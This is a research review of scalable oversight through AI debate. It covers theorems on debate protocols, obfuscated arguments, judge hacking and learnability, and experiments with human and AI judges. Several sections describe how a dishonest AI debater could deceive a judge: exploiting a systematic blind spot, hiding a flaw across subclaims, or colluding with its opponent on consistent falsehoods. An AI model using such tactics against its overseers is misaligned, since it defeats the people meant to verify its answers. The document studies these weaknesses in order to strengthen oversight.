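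The Singapore Consensus gives much more space to harms that are already happening, including cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage vulnerable people's harmful beliefs. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because efforts to prevent harm were proving insufficient. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases the incentive to use the methods was missing, and a new theorem or a better judge would not supply it.

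Anthropic falls between the two. It is concerned with catastrophes that future systems might cause, but asks what research people can do today that would be useful to developers later.

Preparing for much stronger systems also requires different experiments. Newer models score higher on most tests because they are more capable, so a rising score does not show that oversight has improved. UK AISI therefore asks for realistic problems on which stronger models do no better than weaker ones, or do worse. It also wants a benchmark for judging research advice, with scores that do not simply follow general progress in AI. Its alignment team is also concerned that sandwiching experiments may hide failures that would appear on harder tasks, because tasks that people can easily oversee may be unusually favorable to oversight methods.

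The agendas also differ on whether better oversight necessarily makes people safer. UK AISI's alignment team made better oversight the starting point of its plan to train honest systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could use the same methods to build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably. They urge caution about "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that has no net benefit for safety. Better oversight should reduce the risk if developers would train the stronger systems anyway, but it could make the danger arrive sooner if poor oversight is part of what holds them back.

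### What mentors choose to supervise

Research fellowships can show which of these ideas people are acting on, because a mentor who offers a project commits time to it. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) examines four programs: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg, who had been applying for research jobs in AI safety, collected projects and mentors' research streams from the programs' public lists and labeled each with its themes. Garg sees a fellowship project as a bet on a research direction, and wanted to know which directions the field was choosing for new researchers.

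A count like this measures what mentors are willing to supervise, which may differ from what the field most needs. The totals also depend on how projects are labeled. SPAR, which uses its own theme labels, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One, proposed by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, aimed to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop the model before it acts. SPAR labeled the project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), so a count by theme could include it three times.

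For summer 2026, a coalition of mentors at MATS offered experimental projects on subjects that overlap with Anthropic's agenda, including AI control, scalable oversight and the internal workings of models. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* describes a stream in which two of Resolution's founders supervise both experiments and proofs. The stream gives newcomers a way into this kind of work, though Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring.

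Program organizers also influence the mix of research themes. After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS decided to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" in its research portfolio. A change in a theme's share from one year to the next may therefore reflect a few organizers' decision rather than a change in what researchers think is missing.

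## What proofs about debate show

UK AISI's plan for debate depends on the claim that the game rewards correct answers when the debaters play it well. Since 2018, computer scientists have proved theorems about when this is true. The first theorem relied on very unrealistic assumptions, and much of the later work is an attempt to replace them with ones that real models and judges might meet.

### How a debate works

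*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI systems. Both receive the same question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from leaving the other's mistakes unchallenged.

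In one of their examples, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early might have decided without knowing about the passport, but each debater had a reason to supply the fact the other left out. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because changing the argument counts as admitting defeat. This rule keeps the debate short, because the judge follows a single line of argument instead of weighing every advantage of every destination.

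The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One reason to expect this is that any argument for a false conclusion needs at least one false step, and the opponent only has to expose one.

An arithmetic dispute, adapted from a prime-counting example in the same paper, shows the mechanism more exactly. Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, which is 51,200. Alice claims it is 51,500. She has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to 51,500. If they do, at least one must be wrong, because the total is wrong. Alice gives 25,700 for the first half, which is correct, and 25,800 for the second, which is 300 too high. Bob points to the second half, and Alice has to split those 512 numbers in the same way. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds only one number is left. Alice says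 it is 341, but the judge looks at the list and sees 41, so Bob wins.

The judge did ten additions and looked up one number. If Alice had given the true total and true subtotals, the debate would have ended at a correct number whichever halves Bob chose, and Alice would have won. Alice therefore does best by telling the truth from the start. But this works only because Bob can add up the numbers and see which half is wrong. If Bob chose halves at random, the debate would reach Alice's one false number only one time in 1,024.

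### Questions far beyond the judge

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, n. If n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. NP contains the problems, such as sudoku, where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns. Each class includes the one before it.

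Irving and colleagues match these classes to kinds of supervision. A judge who answers questions alone can handle P. If one AI system proposes solutions for the judge to check, the two can handle NP. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win if there is some statement x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob makes:

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every" to the formula. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE. This gives the 2018 theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

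The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an algorithm suited to the problem that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. Still, the theorem shows that a judge can use debate to settle questions far too hard for it to answer, or even check, alone.

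### Debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need an exponential number of steps to win, which no real system could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

The proofs treat human judgment as a black box that the debaters and the judge can consult but cannot look inside. A task is a long list of instructions, some of which call for a human verdict. For example, a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding what counts as a clear flaw takes human judgment.

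In the simplest version with a short judging step, Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Bob names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. The debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of each debater that have not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

People do not always agree, so another version uses probabilities. Alice might exclude a study and predict that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The debaters also generate random numbers jointly, so neither can choose a convenient outcome. This deals with a problem Irving and colleagues had left open, that in a simulation with random events, a dishonest Alice could pick events that were each plausible but together led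 to an extremely unlikely result.

Under these rules, the honest debater can win with little more work than the task requires, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. When verdicts are probabilistic, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority result of repeated debates raises that figure. The number of human verdicts needed does not grow with the length of the task.

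That number, though constant, can still be very large. It depends on K, the theorem's measure of how sensitive the conclusion is to human opinion. If the probability of every human verdict shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. With K at 1, the published rules require about 20 million human verdicts to settle a single objection, and the number grows with K². The proof is about how the number grows and doesn't establish the smallest number that would work. A computer-checked version uses different constants.

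The guarantee also requires that Alice write an argument people could check in full, given enough time, and that both debaters predict human verdicts accurately. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that such proofs treat human judgments as correct by definition, so they cannot show what happens when people are wrong. Competition may not be essential, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops similarly efficient methods for tasks of this kind with only one AI system.

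### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document in advance why every piece of the code works. The halving method takes less work because Alice explains only what Bob disputes, but Bob has to know which part to dispute. Alice may be able to divide the problem so that he cannot know. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments.

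Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob has to guess which. Alice then subdivides the range Bob picks, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor. Alice wins even though both debaters knew the original claim was false. Here Bob could show the judge the quick test instead, if the rules allowed it. The problem is more worrying when Bob has good reason to doubt Alice but the judge cannot check that reason.

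*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides it further. Bob then estimates the probabilities of the new parts, which together imply a probability for the subclaim. If that differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, Alice earns a reward proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses the same amount. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

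Suppose Alice divides a false claim into eight subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 7/8 chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/8. If Alice hides the flaw the same way in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to at most 1/64. Bob never finds the flaw, but Alice earns very little because Alice cannot show that Bob's doubts were unreasonable.

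A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim by casting a little doubt on every part of the argument. The method therefore works best when small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it by ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% doubts can add up to a 10% doubt. But if 60 out of 90 studies support a drug, 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4, and it stays 4 for 600 studies out of 900.

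The theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice that has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the depth of the argument. Second, for any Alice, some Bob can limit Alice's average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions Alice answers correctly. If Bob plays well, developers can therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded. The second part holds even when Alice's argument is unstable. The method may reject a true answer that has only fragile arguments behind it, which makes debate less useful but not less safe.

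Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing effort as comparable to Alice's, but their upper limit on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With the eight subclaims in the example, this factor is nearly 17 million. They therefore assume that q is small and does not grow with the size of the problem. The guarantee also covers only the average result over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

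The main theorem was wrong when it first appeared because it used a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and are co-authors on the corrected version from July 2026.

### How much the judge has to read

Human time is one of the most expensive parts of oversight. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of a debate a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They count the bits (zeros and ones) that the judge has to inspect in the question and the transcript, and call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity.

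Any computation on bits consists of simple steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the results of all s steps, and Bob identifies a wrong one. The judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits: log₂ s for the location Bob gives, and three to check the step's two inputs and its result. For a computation with a trillion steps, the judge reads about 43 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the judge needs to read at most a constant multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the question in bits. This class of problems is slightly larger than PSPACE, because the judge may also use advice that is fixed for each question length. The researchers also prove that if the answer can depend on any bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question.

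The paper concludes that about 20 bits are enough for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. The theorems do not establish this, because their upper limit rises with the size of the computation, as the figure of 43 shows. Hard problems may need no more than about 20 bits, but settling this could require a breakthrough on how large a computation particular problems need.

Bits are also a crude measure of human effort. A single bit could record whether one step of an argument is sound, which might take an expert a week to decide. The theorem again assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models would show the same pattern.

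### When the judge is wrong

A judge who is nearly always right can still pick the wrong winner in every debate. Suppose the judge of the 1,024 numbers reads all but one correctly but always misreads a particular 41 as 341. If Alice knows this, it can claim a total of 51,500 and assign the extra 300 to whichever half contains that number. Bob correctly points to the false half each time, which leads the debate to the number the judge misreads. Alice wins every time, although the judge is wrong about fewer than 0.1% of the numbers.

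*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), as showing that systematic judge errors can let a dishonest debater win. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues think a judge's performance on the worst claims a debater can steer toward is crucial, since good average performance may hide a weakness like the misread number. A jury could help if its members had different weaknesses. If three judges each misread a different number, the two who read a given number correctly would always outvote the one who didn't. But if most of the jury shares a bias, a majority vote preserves it, and adding members with the same bias doesn't help.

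Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee that does allow for human mistakes, in a simpler setting where one AI system makes a claim and a person checks it. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. For example, if each check has an even chance of exposing a false claim, five checks would let a false claim through about 3% of the time. But if the person wrongly fails 2% of the checks on true claims, five checks would reject a true claim about 10% of the time. Adding more checks would let fewer false claims through but reject more true ones.

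The guarantee requires a known limit on how often a check passes a false claim, whatever the AI system does. Choosing at random what to check is one way to get such a limit. This would protect against a reviewer's occasional carelessness, but a model could still exploit a blind spot that affects every check. UK AISI has proposed a debate that addresses the same weakness by reporting uncertainty when a few wrong human answers could reverse the result.

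### Whether training would find the winning strategy

Debate is meant to be a way of training AI systems, but most of these theorems describe systems that already play it well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning strategy may exist without training ever finding it. For example, one theorem about prover-estimator debate concerns an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it as well as possible. Alice then answers nearly all questions correctly if the other conditions hold. But the proof constructs a suitable Bob by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers. Nobody could train Bob that way, because the purpose of the debate is to find those answers.

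Lechner and colleagues treat debate as a learning problem. Two debaters face a series of questions before a judge. They do not know in advance how the judge decides, but they know a set of possibilities. For each question, the first debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers the first debater proposes over time.

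Lechner and colleagues give an example in which opposing debaters can propose wrong answers in half of all rounds, for as long as the debates continue, even though each debater tries to minimize the losses that better play would have avoided. Cooperating debaters facing the same judge would make at most one mistake. The researchers suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention.

The example was built to show that adversarial training can fail, so it doesn't show how often that would happen in practice. Cooperative training also has a serious problem. In the model, the cooperating debaters both aim to make few mistakes, but their trainers can't see those mistakes and so can't reward that aim directly. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that if trainers rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, they could agree on statements that sound consistent but are false.

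A second result is that a judge's mistakes can multiply. Let d be the number of wrong answers the best learner would propose in the worst case with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, some sets of possible judges force any learner to propose a number of wrong answers proportional to k × d. For example, if d is 10 and the judge is wrong in 100 of 10,000 rounds, the learner could propose on the order of 1,000 wrong answers, turning a 1% error rate in judging into roughly 10% in the answers. In ordinary learning, the learner is told the answer after each round. If 1% of those answers were wrong, its error rate would approach 1%.

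Irving and colleagues had already raised part of this objection when they asked whether training would settle at an honest equilibrium. They described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then do badly when one of them starts lying again. Lechner and colleagues add a mathematical account of when learning succeeds. The earlier theorems assume that AI's main advantage over people will be raw computing power. Lechner and colleagues think it is more likely to be knowledge about the world that people have not learned, which would make learning central to the theory.

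### What a safety case needs beyond the theorems

The theorems mainly support one of the four claims in UK AISI's safety case for debate, that the game rewards correct answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) sets out the wider argument, which combines theory with experimental evidence. Besides defending the other three claims, about training, deployment and the tolerable rate of error, a developer who relies on the proofs has to show that three conditions hold:

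- The questions have stable arguments, and the debaters can answer the subclaims.
- People judge the final small questions correctly, or make only errors that the debaters cannot exploit.
- The debaters cannot use their freedom in choosing subclaims to hide information.

How much a developer has to assume about real use depends partly on whether the debate continues after training. In the 2018 proposal, developers can stop the debates and use the trained system's answers directly. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob keeps checking Alice's work, and users trust the result unless Bob objects. No person takes part at that stage, so the extra protection depends entirely on Bob still being able and willing to find flaws.

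Several of these points require experiments, but researchers can work on the theorems without access to any model. They need a strong background in a field such as complexity theory, game theory or learning theory. Lechner and colleagues, who work mostly at Canadian universities and research institutes, used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest some proof ideas and examples, then wrote and checked the proofs themselves. One open problem is whether prover-estimator debate needs stable arguments. Another is whether a judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited computing power. A third is which tasks a debate can verify when the judge may be wrong about any small set of questions.

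## Experiments with human judges

Proofs about debate depend on assumptions about the judge that only experiments can check. Most experiments with people build on sandwiching, Cotra's design for testing how well non-experts can oversee a more knowledgeable model.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In Cotra's original proposal, as Bowman and colleagues describe it, the participants adjust the model until they are convinced it does the task well. If the experts then find that it doesn't, the researchers revise the method and start again, until a method works on the first attempt.

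Bowman and colleagues tried the much simpler method of letting people talk to the model. Five participants answered exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, and five others answered questions about stories they had no time to read in full. Each person answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and a different 100 alone. On the exam questions, participants were right 57% of the time alone and 75% with the chatbot, which scored 66% at best by itself. On the stories, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. These averages leave out one person from each group who did better alone than the chatbot did, so they cover only people whom the chatbot had a good chance of helping.

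Participants found some useful tricks, such as restarting the conversation and asking about each answer option separately to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. But they could not reliably tell when they had succeeded. Even when their combined vote on an exam question was as confident as the scale allowed, it was wrong 19% of the time. In Cotra's design, participants stop when they feel convinced, so this overconfidence would make them stop too early.

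The chatbot in this experiment had no instructions to mislead anyone. Judges have a harder task in debate experiments, because one side has to argue for a wrong answer.

### Debates about a hidden text

The debate studies of 2022 to 2024 gave the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them, but they did do better when shown passages that people had picked out from the text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which made no difference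 either.

Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced competitive debaters, as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read a science fiction story and show the judge short quotes from it, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The comparison was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that has an even chance of being wrong. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = .04).

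The presence of an opponent seems to have mattered more to this difference than the amount of evidence. Extra evidence does not explain it, since consultants revealed slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would have had a strong incentive to reveal it.

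Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, with judges reaching 78% accuracy under debate and 80% under consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer, by contrast, fooled the judge 40% of the time. The skill of the dishonest expert therefore limits how demanding an experiment of this kind can be.

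*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested more convincing AI experts. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In separate tests with AI judges, making the experts more persuasive raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. This is good evidence that when experts compete, their persuasiveness can help the judge, although choosing among 16 drafts optimizes a debater for persuasiveness much less than training would.

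Both positive results depended on verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who could not read the original would never find out. A judge who lacks only the text is also easy to help, because once they see the decisive sentence, they can understand it as well as the debaters can. But people overseeing a system that reasons better than they do may see all the evidence and still not know what follows from it.

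### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already have views, unlike the stories in the earlier experiments. They had 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of it judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, with access to reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate's advantage came mainly from judges with mainstream beliefs, and among the skeptics it was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's conference version adds claims about climate change and puts the overall advantage at 4 to 10 points.

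Consultancy does badly in these studies partly because the consultant is wrong about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' published counts show that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges kept responding the same way, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. An ordinary chatbot may well be more accurate than that on such claims. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case, representing a model that has learned in training to sound truthful whether or not it is. The experiments therefore provide evidence about models nobody can trust, but much less evidence about whether debate beats asking a model that is usually honest.

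### Debate without a hidden text

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger experiment with no hidden text and no verified quotes. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side.

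The participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half chose the false one. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. In two of the five experiments, they then discussed the question with other judges. Each person took part in only one session. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy, excluding the effect of any discussion.

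| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

Carro and colleagues adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. The groups add up to 493 people, but the paper gives a total of 507.

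The pattern of changed answers is the best evidence for debate. In the main debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched. Consultancy changed more minds, but it did so about equally often whether people started out wrong (16 of 39) or right (18 of 41). It also raised people's confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 for debate.

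Accuracy after the debate was still low, at 57.6%. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The group had started well below chance, so guessing at random would have raised its accuracy by about nine points. Participants who held the false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, which is still below chance.

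The two discussion experiments offer a check on the main result, because their participants also read a debate and answered alone before meeting anyone. Their gains were smaller, at 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, accuracy among 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people corrected and 25 misled. The combined result is firmer evidence that debate helps and that people end up better than chance, but it suggests an effect nearer to 10 points than 16.

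The evidence that debate did better than consultancy is weaker. Carro and colleagues rely mainly on separate tests of the two groups, and a significant gain in one group but not the other does not establish a difference between them. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a gap that samples of this size would show by chance about a quarter of the time. The debate group gained 19 points more than the consultancy group, but it started 10 points lower and had more room to improve.

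Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. After reading about American policy in the 1970s, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Final accuracy on these questions was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. People who answered the question they had just read about were about as accurate, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign of transfer. But the uncertainty on that comparison is about 14 points in either direction, so accuracy on the related questions could be much lower or no lower at all. Even real transfer might be modest, because a participant who learns from the debate that Concorde carried passengers can use that one fact to answer several of the questions.

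No expert has checked the statements. Carro and colleagues wrote them from sources such as NASA's publications, and some are open to argument. For example, a specialist might dispute the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which they count as true.

The study needed no special access to a model. Carro and colleagues, most of whom work in Argentina, recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, and paid them an average of £10 to £20 an hour. Grants and donated credits for using Anthropic's models helped cover the costs.

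### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues also had AI models that score lower than Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance (p = .068), and consultancy lowered its accuracy by a similar amount. The accuracy of GPT-4o and two Gemini models changed by at most about three points. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too sweeping because GPT-5.2 improved.

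These judges probably knew many of the answers from their training data. All five were right at least 84% of the time before reading anything, so on these questions an AI judge without a debate would have been much more accurate than a person with one. This is weak evidence of how the models would judge questions they could not answer themselves.

To produce AI judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers wrote a belief into each judge's instructions. When that belief was false, debate lowered Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models to judge only from the assigned belief and the debate, ignoring their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that kept a false belief may just have been following its instructions.

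The three small open-weight judges all became less accurate after a debate, though only one drop was statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The order of the arguments contributed a lot to this. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when it came second. Anyone using a small model as a judge should therefore run each debate in both orders and check each result separately before averaging them.

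### Juries and voting

Several judges should do better than one if they make different mistakes. After collecting their data, Carro and colleagues examined this by sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident votes, the figures rose to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

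Both methods gained 19.4 points, but the same 216 people gained only 13 points individually. The rest comes from the arithmetic of majorities. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

With p at 0.45 this is about 0.43, and with p at 0.58 it is about 0.62. Voting moves a group's accuracy further from 50% in whichever direction its members already lean, so it lowered accuracy before the debate and raised it afterward. The weighted vote was right in two more groups than the simple vote both before and after the debate, so weighting did not add to the gain. The votes came from the same people whose individual answers are in the table, so they are not independent confirmation that debate works.

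Discussing the question did not significantly improve participants' accuracy. In one experiment, participants met in a chat room for three to ten minutes after the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each participant discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose by an insignificant three points.

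Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Sonnet 4, some assigned false beliefs, had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Outvoted copies changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for copies in the majority. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. Seven-judge panels that mixed different models gained six points from discussion, but their members also had different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Carro and colleagues did not try voting with mixed panels, an obvious next experiment.

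### Trained persuaders and long technical work

Human-judge experiments are well suited to finding out when people change their minds and whether they know when they are right. When Khan and colleagues kept only debate judgments made with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of them. With a stricter threshold of 85%, Carro and colleagues retained only 28% of judgments, and 75% of those were right. An overseer could use judges' confidence to decide which cases need another look, but the useful threshold would have to come from tests on similar work.

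A dishonest AI system might be much harder to judge than the debaters in these studies. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to win but did not train them to. The debaters did not know what the judge believed, and they could not learn from earlier verdicts which false arguments people accept. Models trained to be honest may also argue badly for things they represent as false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that such models can defend a position they do not hold without any training in dishonesty, but are more persuasive when they agree with it. This puts the wrong side of a debate at a disadvantage that a model that had learned to deceive might not have.

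Even judges who are accurate on average may make systematic errors, as theorists have argued, and such a model could exploit them. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the average case. Michael and colleagues want researchers to train debaters harder, so that the debaters have a chance to find a winning dishonest strategy if one exists. Until someone tries this with human judges, high accuracy may partly reflect the dishonest side's failure to find its best arguments.

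The tasks were also short. A full debate in Carro and colleagues' study was at most 600 words and ended in one choice between two statements. Reviewing a large program or a research paper takes many judgments, and one mistake can make the conclusion wrong. If a reviewer has a 95% chance of judging each of 20 necessary steps correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 36%.

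Giving each person a single step to check may not solve this. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Another study they cite found that AI-written explanations helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept wrong answers when the explanations were convincing.

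## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

Replacing human judges with models allows much larger experiments. Carro and colleagues analyzed about 500 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares several oversight methods on nine sets of questions, using about five million calls to language models.

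Model judges also matter in their own right, because in RLAIF a model supplies the reward. Training needs a verdict on every answer the model tries, so the judge has to run on little compute. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 judges with at most 14 billion parameters each. The best correctly classified answers as right or wrong 89.55% of the time. But these judges were given the reference answer, which an overseer of a more capable system would not have. When three of the judges criticized one another's verdicts and revised them, accuracy fell in every setup tested.

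Using models as judges is convenient, but their verdicts may be a poor guide to how people would respond, as Carro and colleagues' mixed results with AI judges suggest. Kenton and colleagues suspect that language models have had far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, which would put debate at a disadvantage.

### When the judge sees everything

Most early successes with debate came from tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

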